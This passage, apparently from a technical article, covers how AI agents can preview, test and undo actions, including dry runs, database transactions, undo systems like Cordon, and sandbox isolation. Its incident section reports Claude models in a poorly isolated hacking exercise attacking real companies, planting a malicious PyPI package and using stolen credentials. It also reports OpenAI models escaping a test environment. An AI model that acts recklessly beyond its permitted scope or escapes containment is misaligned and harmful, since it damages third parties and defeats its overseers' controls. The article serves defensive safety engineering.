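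The preview also marks values that cannot be determined until the change is made. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the identifier of a resource not yet created appears as "known after apply", whereas a language model might invent a plausible one. A plan can go out of date if someone changes the system before the agent applies it, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again. A plan may also list the deletion of a database without showing that the database holds the company's only copy of some records.

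Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of servers, has a similar option. Its older preview never contacted the server and so missed the server's own checks. In the newer version, described in *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the request and returns the result without storing it. Add-on components that inspect requests could have side effects, so Kubernetes refuses the preview unless they all declare that they have none. If a declaration is wrong, the preview may still change something. According to the documentation of Knative, an extension of Kubernetes, the preview starts no programs and contacts no external systems. It can therefore accept a valid configuration for a program that would crash on starting.

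### Transactions and undo

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. According to PostgreSQL's *Transactions*, other users cannot see the changes until the program commits them, and the command `ROLLBACK` cancels them before that point. An agent can therefore make the real change, inspect the result and decide whether to keep it. Some small effects remain after a rollback. For example, PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* notes that automatic counters do not go back, so a canceled invoice can leave a gap in the numbering.

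Rollback works only while the transaction is open. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a database tool that committed every update before returning control to the agent, so a later `ROLLBACK` could not undo those updates.

Reversing a committed change takes a new action, which can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi say an undo is exact only if the earlier state was completely recorded, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their test, an agent edited a file, a person then changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved file erased the person's change in all four variants. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged.

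The same problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added to it. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the starting state would not have revealed the loss.

Some undo systems are designed specifically for agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes one that logs each action and, if a task fails, works backwards through the log, running the reversing action that developers have declared for each tool. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects instead. It makes local changes in a shadow copy of the workspace, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing anything.

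Checking the whole task can reveal risks that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarizes the log and prepares to post the summary in a team chat. In another, a clean-up command stays inside a permitted folder but would delete more files than the policy allows, so Cordon discards the deletions before they reach the real files.

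In its developers' tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect, while methods adapted from existing defenses stopped 14. The developers designed these workflows around risks that build up over several steps, which favors their system. Cordon copies the workspace for each command, so commands start more slowly in large workspaces. It also cannot take back a message after releasing it.

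Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found one of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Where only a learned model is available

An agent's operator cannot copy another company's website and its hidden records, or test a message on the person who will receive it. Some companies offer a test mode, for example for payments, which is better than a prediction. Without one, a learned model may be the only way to preview the result. The Qwen Team says it simulates professional software in text partly because some of it is private and has no public version to run. Long and colleagues designed Trace2Env for systems that developers can no longer reach but still have recordings of.

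Many of the tools that agents use have effects that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers by how easily their effects can be reversed. Of the 203 tools that change something, they provisionally labeled 115 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 labels with an AI's help and agreed with only 75. Most of Sufi's ratings for the other 73 were stricter, so the original labels may understate how hard the tools' effects are to reverse.

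### When isolation fails

A textual world model has one clear safety advantage over a sandbox because it predicts what a command would do without running it. If it predicts that a command would delete every file, the files are still there. A sandbox does run the command, so it is safe only if it is isolated from everything else.

That isolation failed in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. All of them occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude models to find a secret on a fictional network and stated that they had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did have it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three:

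- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. It ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

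The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behavior, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

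These exercises were not dry runs, and the models were told to attack and ran without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are little evidence of how often an ordinary sandbox fails. They show that a sentence in a prompt does not isolate anything, and that an operator can't rely on the agent to notice a mistake. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and recommends checking every route to the internet beforehand. Even a properly closed sandbox can have an unknown flaw. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used such a flaw to escape from an isolated test environment and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

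A textual dry run avoids this risk only if the surrounding software sends the proposed command to the world model and nowhere else. Giving the world model access to live systems weakens this separation. In that case, the operator should give it a read-only account instead of telling it not to make changes.

### Combining predictions with real data

A textual simulator can forget an earlier change or contradict itself. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by storing the state in a real database. GPT-5 designs the tables for a fictional application, fills them with sample data and writes the program behind each tool. Every tool call reads or changes the database, so an order the agent cancels at step 3 is still canceled at step 30. The team produced 1,000 such environments, averaging 35 tools each, for about $57 per hundred.

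They compared training in these environments with training in a simulator where GPT-5 wrote every reply, using the same tasks and tools. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 on a tool-use benchmark before training, 65.9 after training with the databases and 52.5 after training with the text simulator. On τ²-Bench the gap was smaller, at 33.5 percent with the databases and 31.3 percent with the text simulator.

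The results suggest that consistent answers help agents learn, but those answers can still be wrong. In a sample of 100 environments, one AI reviewer found bugs in 74 percent and another in 83 percent. Many involved unusual inputs that the program did not handle. However, errors in the environment affected only about 4 percent of training runs. The applications are also invented, so a dry run for a real company would need a program built on that company's own rules and records.

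Another combination is to look up missing facts in the real system before predicting, as in the system described earlier that reads files and database entries. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, address the question of which facts to check. Their agent keeps a list of beliefs about the environment and gives each belief $i$ a priority at step $t$:

$$\rho_i(t) = c_i + d_i(t) + s_i(t) + u_i(t)$$

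Here $c_i$ is the belief's importance to the task, $d_i$ its relevance to the proposed action, $s_i$ the time since the last check and $u_i$ the agent's uncertainty. If the priority of the highest-ranked belief reaches a threshold, the agent checks that belief, corrects it and plans again. In the disk example, the belief that off-site copies exist would have a high $d_i$ even if $u_i$ were low.

Checking made the agent's beliefs more accurate in three small artificial environments, but each check uses a step that the agent could have spent on the task. A check is well worth the step before a permanent deletion, but not before every click.

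### Choosing a test for three actions

The best test for deleting files is a real copy and a trial restore. In the disk example, the agent should first list the exact files and check whether the off-site copies exist. If they don't, it should copy the backups to separate storage that the delete command cannot reach, then restore one to confirm that the copy works. Moving the files to a trash folder on the same disk would be easy to undo but would not free any space. A textual dry run can help identify problems that the copy would not reveal, such as another program that still looks for the files in the old folder.

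A sent email can't be undone, so the message should wait in an outbox first. A program can check the recipients and attachments exactly, and a textual world model can then predict what the message would reveal and how the reader might respond. A person should approve the message if it contains private information or makes a commitment.

Approving every message would be tiring, so Waghmare and Sufi's system lets the agent send data to approved destinations without asking. Otherwise, once the agent has read any data, it needs approval for actions that could send data out. They tested this policy on recorded sessions, where it would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a specific action. A simpler rule that asks before changes would have paused 18. The 11 additional cases all depended on treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209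 harmless sessions, the policy would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per session.

An agent should test a change to a shared database inside a transaction. Suppose it has to cancel about 400 old orders. It can open a transaction, make the change and count the affected rows. If the count is 40,000, it rolls back and nobody else sees the mistake. An open transaction can block other people's changes to the same rows, so longer tests should run on a restored copy of the database.

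A textual dry run is useful here mainly for effects outside the database, such as a nightly program that emails every customer with a canceled order. The agent should look for such programs before committing. It should also save the old values, so that a later undo can restore only the orders that nobody has changed since.
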